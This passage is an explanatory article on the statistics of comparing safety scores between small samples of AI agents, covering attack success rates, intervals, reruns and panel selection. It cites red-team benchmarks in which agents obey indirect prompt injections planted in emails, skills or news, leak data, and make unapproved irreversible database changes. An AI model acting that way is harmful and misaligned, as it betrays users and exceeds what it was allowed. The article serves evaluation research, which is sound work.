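# Statistical validity of safety comparisons between small samples of deployed AI agents

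## What a comparison of safety scores claims

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and takes actions for a user, such as reading email, editing files, running code or sending messages, often with little supervision. Because these actions can cause harm, developers and outside researchers test agents for safety. They put an agent in a test situation, such as an inbox containing an attacker's message, record what the agent does, and count how often it causes harm. They use these counts to conclude that one agent is safer than another, or that a type of agent is safe or unsafe.

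Many of these studies test only a handful of agents, each on a few dozen or a few hundred test cases. The scores would have been different with other test cases, agents, attackers or scoring methods. How much this matters depends on what the researchers conclude. A claim about what five agents did in one test needs far less evidence than a claim about agents in general, and authors often don't say which they mean.

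### One model in two products

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an AI agent system as one or more generative AI models plus scaffolding, the software that gives them tools to act with (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). The language model is the *base model*. On its own, it has no memory from one call to the next and cannot act, as Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues explain in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026). The *scaffold*, which many papers call a harness, supplies the prompts, tools, memory and permissions, and runs the loop in which the model reads the current state, chooses an action and sees the result. An *agent system* is one base model running in one scaffold with fixed settings, and a safety score applies to that whole system.

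*ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own computers; Nanobot, a lighter program with similar tools; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with tighter limits on network and file access. In each test the agent worked through a long conversation in a simulated workplace, with colleagues, files and a mail archive. Late in the conversation the user asked it to process some email, including a message from an attacker posing as a trusted sender. Planting text in material that an agent will read is called *indirect prompt injection*. The email attacks succeeded in 45.0% of cases in OpenClaw, 62.5% in Nanobot and 58.3% in NemoClaw. Any answer to how safely Claude Sonnet 4.6 handles email therefore has to specify the product.

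The gap between products is sometimes smaller. In tests on the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 66.2% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 65.0% of the time in OpenClaw. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 9.5% in Anthropic's software and 12.5% in OpenClaw. An evaluator therefore cannot assume in advance whether the scaffold has a large effect.

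### From a run to a score

A *scenario* is one test case: a task, an environment and usually an attack or a temptation to cause harm. A *run* is one execution of one agent system on one scenario. Each run produces a log of everything the agent did, and a *judge* (a fixed rule, another model or a person) gives a verdict based on the log. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action, such as putting the attacker's false values into an email draft or overwriting a trusted configuration file. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the same system can behave well in one run and badly in the next. Wei and colleagues therefore ran each scenario three times and took the majority verdict.

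The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attack goals or attempts that the judge counts as successful. The benchmark of Wei and colleagues has 40 email scenarios, eight in each of five professional settings, so an ASR of 45.0% in OpenClaw means 18 successful attacks. The results for the other two scaffolds, Nanobot and NemoClaw, include 58.3%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 40. Every percentage reported for these two fits 24 scenarios per type of attack, but the reported total of 2,520 runs implies that all 40 were used. If Nanobot and NemoClaw were tested on fewer scenarios, some of the gap between the scaffolds may come from the difference in scenarios.

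Small denominators also make scores coarse. *LivePI* (2026), another test of injection attacks, has 50 email cases, so each case moves the score by two percentage points. Its five models scored between 2.0% and 20.0%, or one to ten successful attacks. Scores also depend on how runs are judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a fixed rule counted 15.4%.

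Two studies can both report an attack success rate (ASR) but count different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name suggests a share of attacks, but studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) report the share of *goals* that attackers reached. The public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) counted attempts instead. Its 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attacker who reaches a goal on the tenth attempt has succeeded in 10% of attempts but 100% of goals, so the competition's 8.5% should not be compared with OpenClaw's 45.0%.

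### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a research team that tries two jailbreaking methods on one system. The new method succeeds 65% of the time and the old one 40%. They compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. In both cases, saying that the new rate is higher is a *descriptive* claim, which concerns only the attacks in the test or the patients in the trial.

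A doctor who reads the trial wants to know whether the treatment would also raise survival among other patients. A claim that it would is *inferential*, because it draws a conclusion about a wider population from the cases observed. Statisticians distinguish the *estimate*, the number a study produces, from the *estimand*, the exact quantity in a defined population that the estimate is meant to approximate. The trial's 65% is an estimate of the three-year survival rate that the new treatment would give across all patients with the disease, which is the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who think they are comparing attack success rates (ASRs) are really comparing estimands, with the ASRs as evidence.

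Calling the treatment *better* is an *evaluative* claim, which also requires that survival be an adequate measure of "better", given side effects and perhaps cost. The same requirement is easy to miss when comparing agents. In OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an overall attack success rate (ASR) of 40.0% across all attack types. It leaked data in 65% of the cases that aimed at leaks, but never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action. For someone worried mostly about deleted files, the overall ASR would be a poor measure of its safety.

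Scores for coding agents show how much a descriptive claim can differ from an inferential one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the top entries solved 79.2% and 78.8%. The descriptive claim, that one solved two more tasks than the other, is true. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) tested all 45 pairs among the top ten entries for a statistically clear difference of at least two percentage points. Five pairs met that standard. In 39, the gap was too small or too uncertain to name a winner, and in the remaining pair the answer depended on how much weight each source of tasks received. These scores measure ability rather than safety, but the arithmetic of a success rate is the same for both.

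### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the estimands are worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. *Measurement validity* requires that each ASR measures its estimand.

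To check either condition, an evaluator has to write the estimand down. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a *threat model* of three parts:

- the success criteria, which define exactly what behaviour counts as harm;
- a distribution of goals, meaning the range of things attackers want and how common each is;
- the conditions, meaning what the attacker knows, controls and can spend.

The tests by Wei and colleagues fit this form fairly well. The agent must complete the harmful action. The attacker's goals include leaking data, altering files and redirecting payments. The attacker cannot touch the model, its system prompt or the scaffold, but can plant text in exactly one place where the agent will come across it. But the tests give no reason to think that real attackers pursue these goals in these proportions.

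Comparing two safety scores makes sense only if every part of the threat model is the same for both. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that people cite eight well-known test suites for the same kind of claim about deployment, even though the suites measure different things. For example, the 250 safe prompts in XSTest measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences in test conditions are harder to see. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan attacked several models with an automated attacker that it had trained against Claude models. Beam's developers rightly urge caution in comparing the results across models, because a low score for a non-Claude model may show only that the attacker was trained against different models.

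Validity can fail even when the threat model is the same for both systems. The test cases may not represent the goals in that threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activities, a category with a reported ASR above 80% on two GPT models. Only one of the ten asked for something that clearly broke the rules. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, yet a helpful answer to any of them counted as a successful attack. The judge may also make errors, and make them more often on one system than on the other.

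A common way to make scores comparable is to run the same test on every system. This helps, but identical procedures are neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair comparison. If one developer trained its model on the test questions, the test no longer measures the same thing in that model as in the others, and a fair comparison of toxic speech in English and French needs different test items. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, similarly recommends that evaluators always score outputs by the same criteria, but allows them to adapt prompts to each model when they want to see its best performance. The guidance does not cover agents, attacks on safeguards, or the interpretation of results.

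One successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, however rarely such attacks succeed, so none of this is an objection to looking for weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues direct their argument at people who compare success rates.

### How far a claim reaches

An inferential claim can be narrow or broad. The table lists three scopes for the email example and what could have been different at each, by chance or by choice.

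| Scope of the claim | In the email example | What could have come out differently |
|---|---|---|
| These systems on these scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw and in Nanobot, on the emails in the test | The behaviour of the agent from run to run; the judge's verdicts |
| These systems on similar scenarios | The same two systems, on other emails of the same sort | All of the above, and the choice of scenarios and the wording of the attacks |
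| Systems of this kind | All agents that run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, or personal assistants in general | All of the above, and the choice of base models, scaffolds and their combinations |

Whatever scope the evaluator has chosen, the claim becomes broader still if it also covers attackers who use other methods, other scoring rules or other benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a crossed test of five safety benchmarks, found that the choice of scoring procedure affected safety estimates more than the choice of prompts.

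Results can vary by chance even when the scenarios and systems are fixed. Wiedmann and colleagues ran each agent configuration five times on scientific tasks, and in 42% of configurations the agent finished in some runs but not in others.

Performance on these scenarios may not carry over to similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes this distinction for test questions, separating *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the larger population of similar questions. In its analysis of 22 language models, some pairs differed clearly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. Evaluators also need to define "similar". Wei and colleagues replaced coworkers' names in a simulated workplace with job titles, without changing the attacks. Across eight scenarios, the agent then leaked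 19 of 40 secret items, down from all 40. An evaluator has to decide, and state, whether workplaces without names count as similar.

In the broadest claims, the systems tested are also a sample. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how reliably agent benchmarks rank what they test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models when the scaffold was free to vary. The same data can therefore establish which product did better without establishing which model is better. Huang notes that an evaluator needs several scaffolds for each model and several models in each scaffold to support a claim about models alone.

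### Standard errors, intervals and effects

If an evaluator repeated a study many times, each time with a new draw of scenarios, the scores would scatter around some average. The *standard error* is the typical size of that scatter, and an evaluator can estimate it from a single study. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the score, usually about two standard errors to each side. Over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the estimand. This does not mean that the estimand has a 95% probability of lying in the interval from one particular study.

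An interval accounts only for the variation that the evaluator included in the calculation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recalculated standard errors for a safety benchmark and for ratings of political ideology to include error from the choice of judge and the wording of prompts. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Adding test items does not reduce the error from the judge, and it can make the interval miss the estimand more often, because the interval narrows around a score that is still inaccurate.

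Statisticians distinguish *random error*, which raises a score in one repetition and lowers it in the next, from *bias*, which shifts it in the same direction every time. Averaging over more runs or scenarios reduces random error but not bias. If a judge is harsh on only one of two systems, it can produce a difference in scores that isn't real, though a judge equally harsh on both may still rank them correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias, which neither a confidence interval nor a significance test will reveal.

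Finally, an evaluator treats a source of variation as a *fixed effect* if the claim concerns only the cases tested, and as a *random effect* if those cases stand in for a larger population. Messing treats test items and prompts as random and judge models as fixed, because evaluators usually pick a judge on purpose and do not want to generalise to all judges. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) uses simulated data in which three language models grade students' writing. The reliability of the same grades is 0.93 with the models as random and 0.98 with the models as fixed. Kishore writes that the higher figure is legitimate only for the narrower claim about what these three models judge.

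The same holds for a panel of agents. Wei and colleagues chose five base models because they were recent, popular and varied, and tested one of them in two additional scaffolds. This selection is acceptable for a claim about those agent systems. A claim about agents in general treats the panel as a random sample. Because it was not one, the claim needs a separate argument that untested agents would have behaved like the tested ones.

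## Uncertainty from test scenarios and repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator tests two agent systems on 100 scenarios each. Attacks succeed against system A in 12 scenarios and against system B in 20, so the attack success rates (ASRs) are 12% and 20%. How confident the evaluator can be that A would also do better on similar scenarios depends on how easily the draw of scenarios and the randomness of single runs could produce an eight-point gap. Assume for now that the evaluator drew a separate random sample of scenarios for each system and ran each scenario once.

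### The standard error of a difference

Score a successful attack as 1 and a failed one as 0. If attacks succeed with probability p, a single outcome has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent outcomes divides that variance by n. When two scores come from independent samples, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, and the standard error is its square root:

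SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

In the example, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the gap, from about −2 to 18 points. The results are compatible with B being far more vulnerable than A or slightly safer.

The *power* of a study is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. To detect a gap δ with 80% power in a test at the 5% level, the evaluator needs

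n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

scenarios per system, which comes to about 325 for rates of 12% and 20%. With 100 scenarios the power is only about 34%, so a study of that size would usually miss a real gap of eight points. Since δ enters as a square, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many scenarios.

These formulas come from general statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out such methods for language model evaluations, whose results rarely came with error bars at the time. The Llama 3 report was a recent exception.

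### Testing both systems on the same scenarios

Running both systems on the same scenarios usually gives a narrower interval without requiring more runs. Some scenarios are hard for almost any agent, and this shared difficulty cancels out when the evaluator subtracts the results scenario by scenario. If attacks succeed only against A in b of the n scenarios and only against B in c of them, the standard error of the difference is √[b + c − (c − b)²/n]/n. The table applies this formula to the same totals of 12 and 20.

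| Design | Attacks that succeed against both | Only A | Only B | 95% interval for the gap (points) | Scenarios for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | – | – | – | −2.1 to 18.1 | about 325 per system |
| Same 100 scenarios | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0.3 to 15.7 | about 190 |
| Same 100 scenarios | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1.4 to 14.6 | about 140 |

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) recommends McNemar's test for paired results, which uses only the scenarios on which the two systems differ. The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), where b and c are the numbers of scenarios on which only the first or only the second system succeeds. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With ten shared successes the statistic is 4.1. With eight, the systems differ on 16 scenarios and the statistic is 3.1, which is not significant. The interval in the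 table just excludes zero for the same results, so the choice of method can change the verdict when it depends on so few scenarios.

Pairing requires each system's result on every scenario, not just the totals in a published table. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired differences, their standard errors, and the correlation between the two systems' scores.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

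Rerunning a scenario is easier than writing a new one, so many evaluators run each scenario several times. Runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes (a crude attack that fails once will probably fail again), so the extra runs provide less information than new scenarios would.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variance in single outcomes that comes from differences between scenarios. If ρ is 1, a scenario ends the same way every time. If it is 0, all scenarios have the same success rate, and a rerun is as good as a new scenario. Now let an evaluator run n scenarios m times each, and let σ² be the variance of a single outcome. The part that comes from scenarios, ρσ², averages out only over the n scenarios. The rest, (1 − ρ)σ², averages out over all nm runs. Adding the two gives

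variance of the score = σ²/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, the ratio of the actual variance to the variance with nm independent runs.

With 128 scenarios, three runs of each and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, so the 384 runs are equivalent to about 175 independent ones. At an ASR of 30%, an evaluator who treated all 384 as independent would report a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points instead of the correct 6.8. More reruns would help little, since even an unlimited number on these 128 scenarios would be equivalent to only 128/0.6, or about 213, independent runs.

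For a fixed number of runs, it is best to use as many scenarios as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when scenarios account for five times as much variance as reruns. Running 100 scenarios four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten scenarios 40 times each. Their paper also gives a simpler formula that divides by the total number of runs, but it is correct only if the runs are independent. Reruns are more useful when an agent behaves erratically or the evaluator has no more scenarios. In a hypothetical example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

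Estimates of ρ vary widely. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA, which tests ability at research and tool use, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. For harm, *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) reports a ρ of 0.21 across 100 pairs of model and task. At that value, the 384 runs would give about as much information as 270 independent runs. However, Khurdi wrote the tasks so that agents would fail intermittently, which tends to lower ρ.

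### How far scores move between runs

Khurdi's study shows that one clean run is weak evidence of an agent's safety. Agents worked in a simulated company's customer service and IT systems, and a program compared the database before and after each run to find irreversible changes that the task did not allow. In 2,128 runs of nine models, no model caused such damage in every run of a task. Among the 13 pairs of model and task that produced damage in the development set, a single run caused no damage 80% of the time on average. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 made a change that needed prior approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the change at least once. Because of how Khurdi chose the tasks, the 80% is not an estimate for tasks in real use.

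Averages over many scenarios vary less between runs. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on ordinary tasks after planting attacks in the agents' *skills*, reusable packages of instructions and scripts. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 ran three times on the same 60 cases, and the attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of them, for an average ASR of 43.9% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. If each run had used a fresh sample of 60 cases, the expected standard deviation would have been about 6.4 points. The smaller spread fits a ρ of roughly 0.6, though three runs allow only a very rough estimate. Results for single risk domains, with ten cases each, varied much more, and in one domain the number of successful attacks went from two to six.

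Setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely next word, does not remove this variation. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked teams of trading agents with fake news, hidden instructions and altered prompts. Among decisions where the system would otherwise have chosen differently, their ASR is the share that an attack turned into the trade the attacker wanted. They reran 31 combinations of attack and system three times at temperature 0, on a fixed set of 50 pairs of asset and trading day. The ASR differed by 4.2 percentage points on average between two repetitions of the same combination, and 90% of these differences were 11 points or less. Part of this spread comes from the data attacks, which picked the items to poison at random each time.

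Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the system under test. It can also turn run-to-run variation into variation between questions, which rerunning the same questions cannot reduce. In one of his examples, the variance between questions triples.

Some results vary more between runs. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested DrugAgent, an agent for drug research, three times on the same 50 harmful requests, reworded in the past tense. The requests succeeded 50%, 30% and 26% of the time. Independent runs would not normally differ this much, so something other than the model's randomness may have changed between them. However, this is one configuration among many, and the most extreme of many results will look surprising even when only chance is involved. None of these figures include the variation between separate searches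 by an adaptive attacker.

With 50 or 60 scenarios, the standard deviation between runs is typically about four points. Two single runs of the same unchanged system will often differ by five points and occasionally by more than ten. A developer who reruns a test after a small change to an agent can easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the change.

### Scenarios that share a source

Scenarios can also resemble each other. Evaluators often write several attacks for one simulated workplace, or produce many cases from one template. If an agent handles that workplace badly, it will do badly in all the scenarios set there. The design effect applies here too, with m as the number of scenarios per source. If ρ were just 0.1 within each professional setting, the 40 email scenarios of Wei and colleagues, eight per setting, would be equivalent to only about 24 independent ones.

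Miller handles this with *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences that needs no separate estimate of ρ. For every pair of results from the same cluster, the evaluator multiplies the two deviations from the overall average. The sum of these products, divided by n², goes into the variance:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in one cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller computed the clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests of ability. On DROP, where several questions refer to one passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM,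 which has the same maths problems in many languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A ratio of 3.05 means that the DROP questions gave only about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions would.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against real results. On a set of maths problems made from templates, the standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only ten templates. Tasks from the same software project were much less alike than problems from the same template. For a typical coding agent, the project accounted for only about 3% of the variance in results on SWE-bench Verified, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

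Corrections that use only the evaluated data are unreliable when there are few clusters. The cluster bootstrap, a common method, estimates the error by resampling whole clusters many times. In Qiu's tests, its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one, because a single project gives no information about differences between projects. Qiu instead estimated ρ from a pilot or from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark and widened the ordinary intervals to match. For the average success rate per attempt, the widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time. Evaluators whose data have both reruns and shared sources can fit a multilevel model, which estimates each layer of variation separately.

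### Small samples and rare failures

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated how well such intervals work on small tests. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each rate and test size, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

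The problem is worse for rare failures than this average suggests. If no attack succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, so the normal interval shrinks to a single point at zero. A system with a true ASR of 2% will show no successes in 13% of tests with 100 scenarios. The interval therefore contains the true rate at most 87% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for a single success rate. The *Wilson interval* moves the centre towards 50% and never leaves the range from 0 to 100%. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

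[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian alternative initially treats all rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. After s successes in n trials, the rate has a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval covers its central 95%. For the lowest score in *LivePI*, one successful attack in 50, the normal interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, the Wilson interval from 0.4% to 10.5%, and the Bayesian interval from 0.5% to 10.4%.

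The main simulation favoured the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the flat distribution that the method assumes as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the normal interval. In small clustered samples, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that missed the true value too often, and only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage. The choice of method matters less when rates are moderate. For 12 successes in 100 and 20 in 100, an interval for the difference built from two Wilson intervals runs from −2.3 to 18.2 points, almost the same as before.

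Evaluators of safe systems often see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Zero failures in 100 scenarios are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 scenarios without a failure. If the 100 runs were 25 scenarios run four times each, the limit could be as high as 11%, depending on how similar the repeated runs are.

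The limit is even looser for a single scenario. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, ran each combination of task, model and scaffold four times. It warns that zero compromises in four runs do not establish that a combination is always safe. By the same formula, four clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

Two systems can differ greatly in safety even if a test finds no significant difference between them. Jin and colleagues tried two defences on their 60 cases. Successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 with written safety instructions for Codex, and went from 19 to 20 with automatic guardrails for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They report that the instructions reduce attack success and the guardrails do not. The 95% interval for the change in attack success rate, calculated from the totals, runs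 from −29 to +5 percentage points for the instructions and from −15 to +18 for the guardrails. Both intervals include zero. The guardrails may be useless, but the data are also consistent with a reduction of up to 15 points. A paired analysis would probably narrow both intervals.

To show that two systems are about equally safe, an evaluator can use *two one-sided tests*:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a margin Δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
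2. Test the hypothesis that the true difference is −Δ or lower.
3. Test the hypothesis that it is +Δ or higher.
4. Claim equivalence only if the data reject both hypotheses, each at the 5% level.

This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval for the guardrails runs from −12 to +16 points, so they fail the test at a margin of either five or ten points. If the guardrails made no difference, showing this to within five points with 80% power would take about 1,500 cases per condition without pairing, and showing it to within ten points would take about 380.

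The margin must suit the failure rate and the harm. A margin of five percentage points may be acceptable for comparing systems that fail a third of the time, but not systems that fail 2% of the time. An evaluator who only wants to show that a cheaper system is not meaningfully less safe needs only the one of the two tests that rules out a worse result.

### Many comparisons in one table

A league table of ten systems contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally safe and an evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, on average about two pairs would differ significantly by chance. The probability of at least one such false positive would be about 60%.

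The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 45 tests, a difference is significant only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the systems were equally safe) is below 0.0011. For two systems with 100 scenarios each and rates like those of A and B, the gap would have to reach about 17 points instead of 10. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. If a few false alarms are acceptable, the evaluator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of reported differences that are false alarms.

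Correcting for multiple comparisons would change some of the findings of Na and colleagues, who ran 20 pairwise tests between types of attack and mention no correction. Thirteen of the p-values are below 0.001 and remain significant under Holm's method. The difference between hidden instructions in social media posts and a hijacked trading agent (p = 0.017) is no longer significant. The difference between those hidden instructions and a persuasive rogue agent, when the attacker wanted the system to sell, has a reported p-value of 0.003 and remains significant. But Na and colleagues ran the persuasion attack twice on each case, and 0.003 matches a calculation that treats the two runs as independent. Counting each case once gives about 0.008, just above Holm's threshold of 0.007.

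Evaluators can also make fewer comparisons. If they choose one reference system and compare the other nine only with it, the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.0056, and a gap of about 14 points is enough for significance. They have to choose the reference before seeing the scores, because part of the top system's lead is probably luck.

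## What a handful of agents can say about agents in general

An evaluator who makes a claim about AI agents in general is treating the tested systems as a sample from a wider population. If the evaluator tests five systems, the sample size is five, even if they run thousands of scenarios.

### Which agents exist

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. They began by asking AI research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the most significant agents, which produced 95 candidates. They compared these with other lists, one of which has over 600 entries, consulted two experts on Chinese products, and applied three sets of criteria:

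- *Agency.* The agent works with little supervision, breaks high-level goals into steps, changes things in its environment and copes with loosely specified tasks. Every agent had to meet all four conditions.
- *Impact.* The agent attracts at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to one of several groups of leading AI companies. One of these was enough.
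- *Practicality.* The public can use the agent, it works without software engineering, and it serves general purposes.

Of the 30 agents, 13 automate business processes, 12 are chat applications with tools (such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code), and 5 operate a browser or a whole device.

Different selection criteria would give a different population of agents. The Index leaves out agents that companies use only internally and agents built for a single field, such as GitHub Copilot for coding. OpenClaw, the assistant from the email example, is not among the 95 candidates because it became widely known only in early 2026. Staufer and colleagues warn that smaller or newer agents may pose risks that the Index does not capture.

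An evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give each agent. Suppose one agent has 80% of all users and an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, while four others each have 5% of users and an ASR of 40%. The average ASR is 34% if all agents count equally, but 16% if they are weighted by number of users. The number of agents is debatable too, because nine of the business products let customers choose the base model, and each choice makes a different agent system.

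Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The main exceptions come from Chinese developers, who run their own models. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. They found agent-specific system cards (developers' reports on risks and tests) for only four agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code fits this group only loosely, because its entry refers to a section in the system card of a base model, Claude Opus 4.5.

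All four agents with system cards come from companies that build both the model and the scaffold. Many of the other products combine the seller's scaffold with another company's model. The published evaluations therefore cover an unusual group of agents.

### How agents get into a test

Few evaluators draw agents at random. They tend to pick famous ones, as Wei and colleagues did when they chose recent and popular base models. They also need access, which favours open-source scaffolds and models that anyone can call over the internet. In the Index, 23 of the 30 products are fully closed source, and a business platform may need a paying customer to set it up before anyone can test it. A system must also be able to finish the test to be included.

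The last condition can remove a good part of a panel. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) reran the official code of four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers to see whether the benchmarks could replace one another for ranking models. In R-Judge, a model judges records of agents' actions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to indirect prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. One model dropped out of R-Judge because 21% of its answers were unreadable. Three had no usable result on AgentHarm, which requires built-in support for tools. That left 18 models with scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and only five had a score on AgentDojo.

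More capable models tend to produce valid outputs more often, so a panel that keeps only models with clean results will lean towards capable ones. On InjecAgent, the share of valid outputs ranged from 39% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to 100% for OpenAI's o3-mini, and it tended to be higher for models with better scores on knowledge tests. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 32% of attacks among its valid outputs. That figure falls to 12% if every invalid output counts as a successful attack and rises to 74% if every one counts as safe.

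The resulting bias has a simple form. Let c be the share of the population that had any chance of entering the panel. Then

bias = (1 − c) × (average of agents that could enter − average of agents that could not)

Suppose famous agents make up a third of the population and have an average ASR of 20%, while the rest average 35%. The population average is then 30%, but a panel of only famous agents has an expected average of 20%, regardless of its size.

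### The error in a panel average

Even a random panel can be far off. Each system's score is the population average, plus that system's own deviation from it, plus the measurement error from scenarios and reruns. If these parts are independent, their variances add, and averaging over k systems divides the sum by k:

variance of the panel average = (system variance + measurement variance)/k

If the *system spread* (the standard deviation of true scores across agents) is 15 percentage points and the measurement error is 4 points per system, testing five systems gives a standard error of √[(15² + 4²)/5], or about 6.9 points, for their mean score. The table shows how the standard error changes when the evaluator reduces the measurement error or adds systems.

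| Systems | Measurement error per system | Standard error of the average | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for the score of one more system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 points | 6.9 points | ±19 points | ±47 points |
| 5 | 2 points | 6.8 points | ±19 points | ±46 points |
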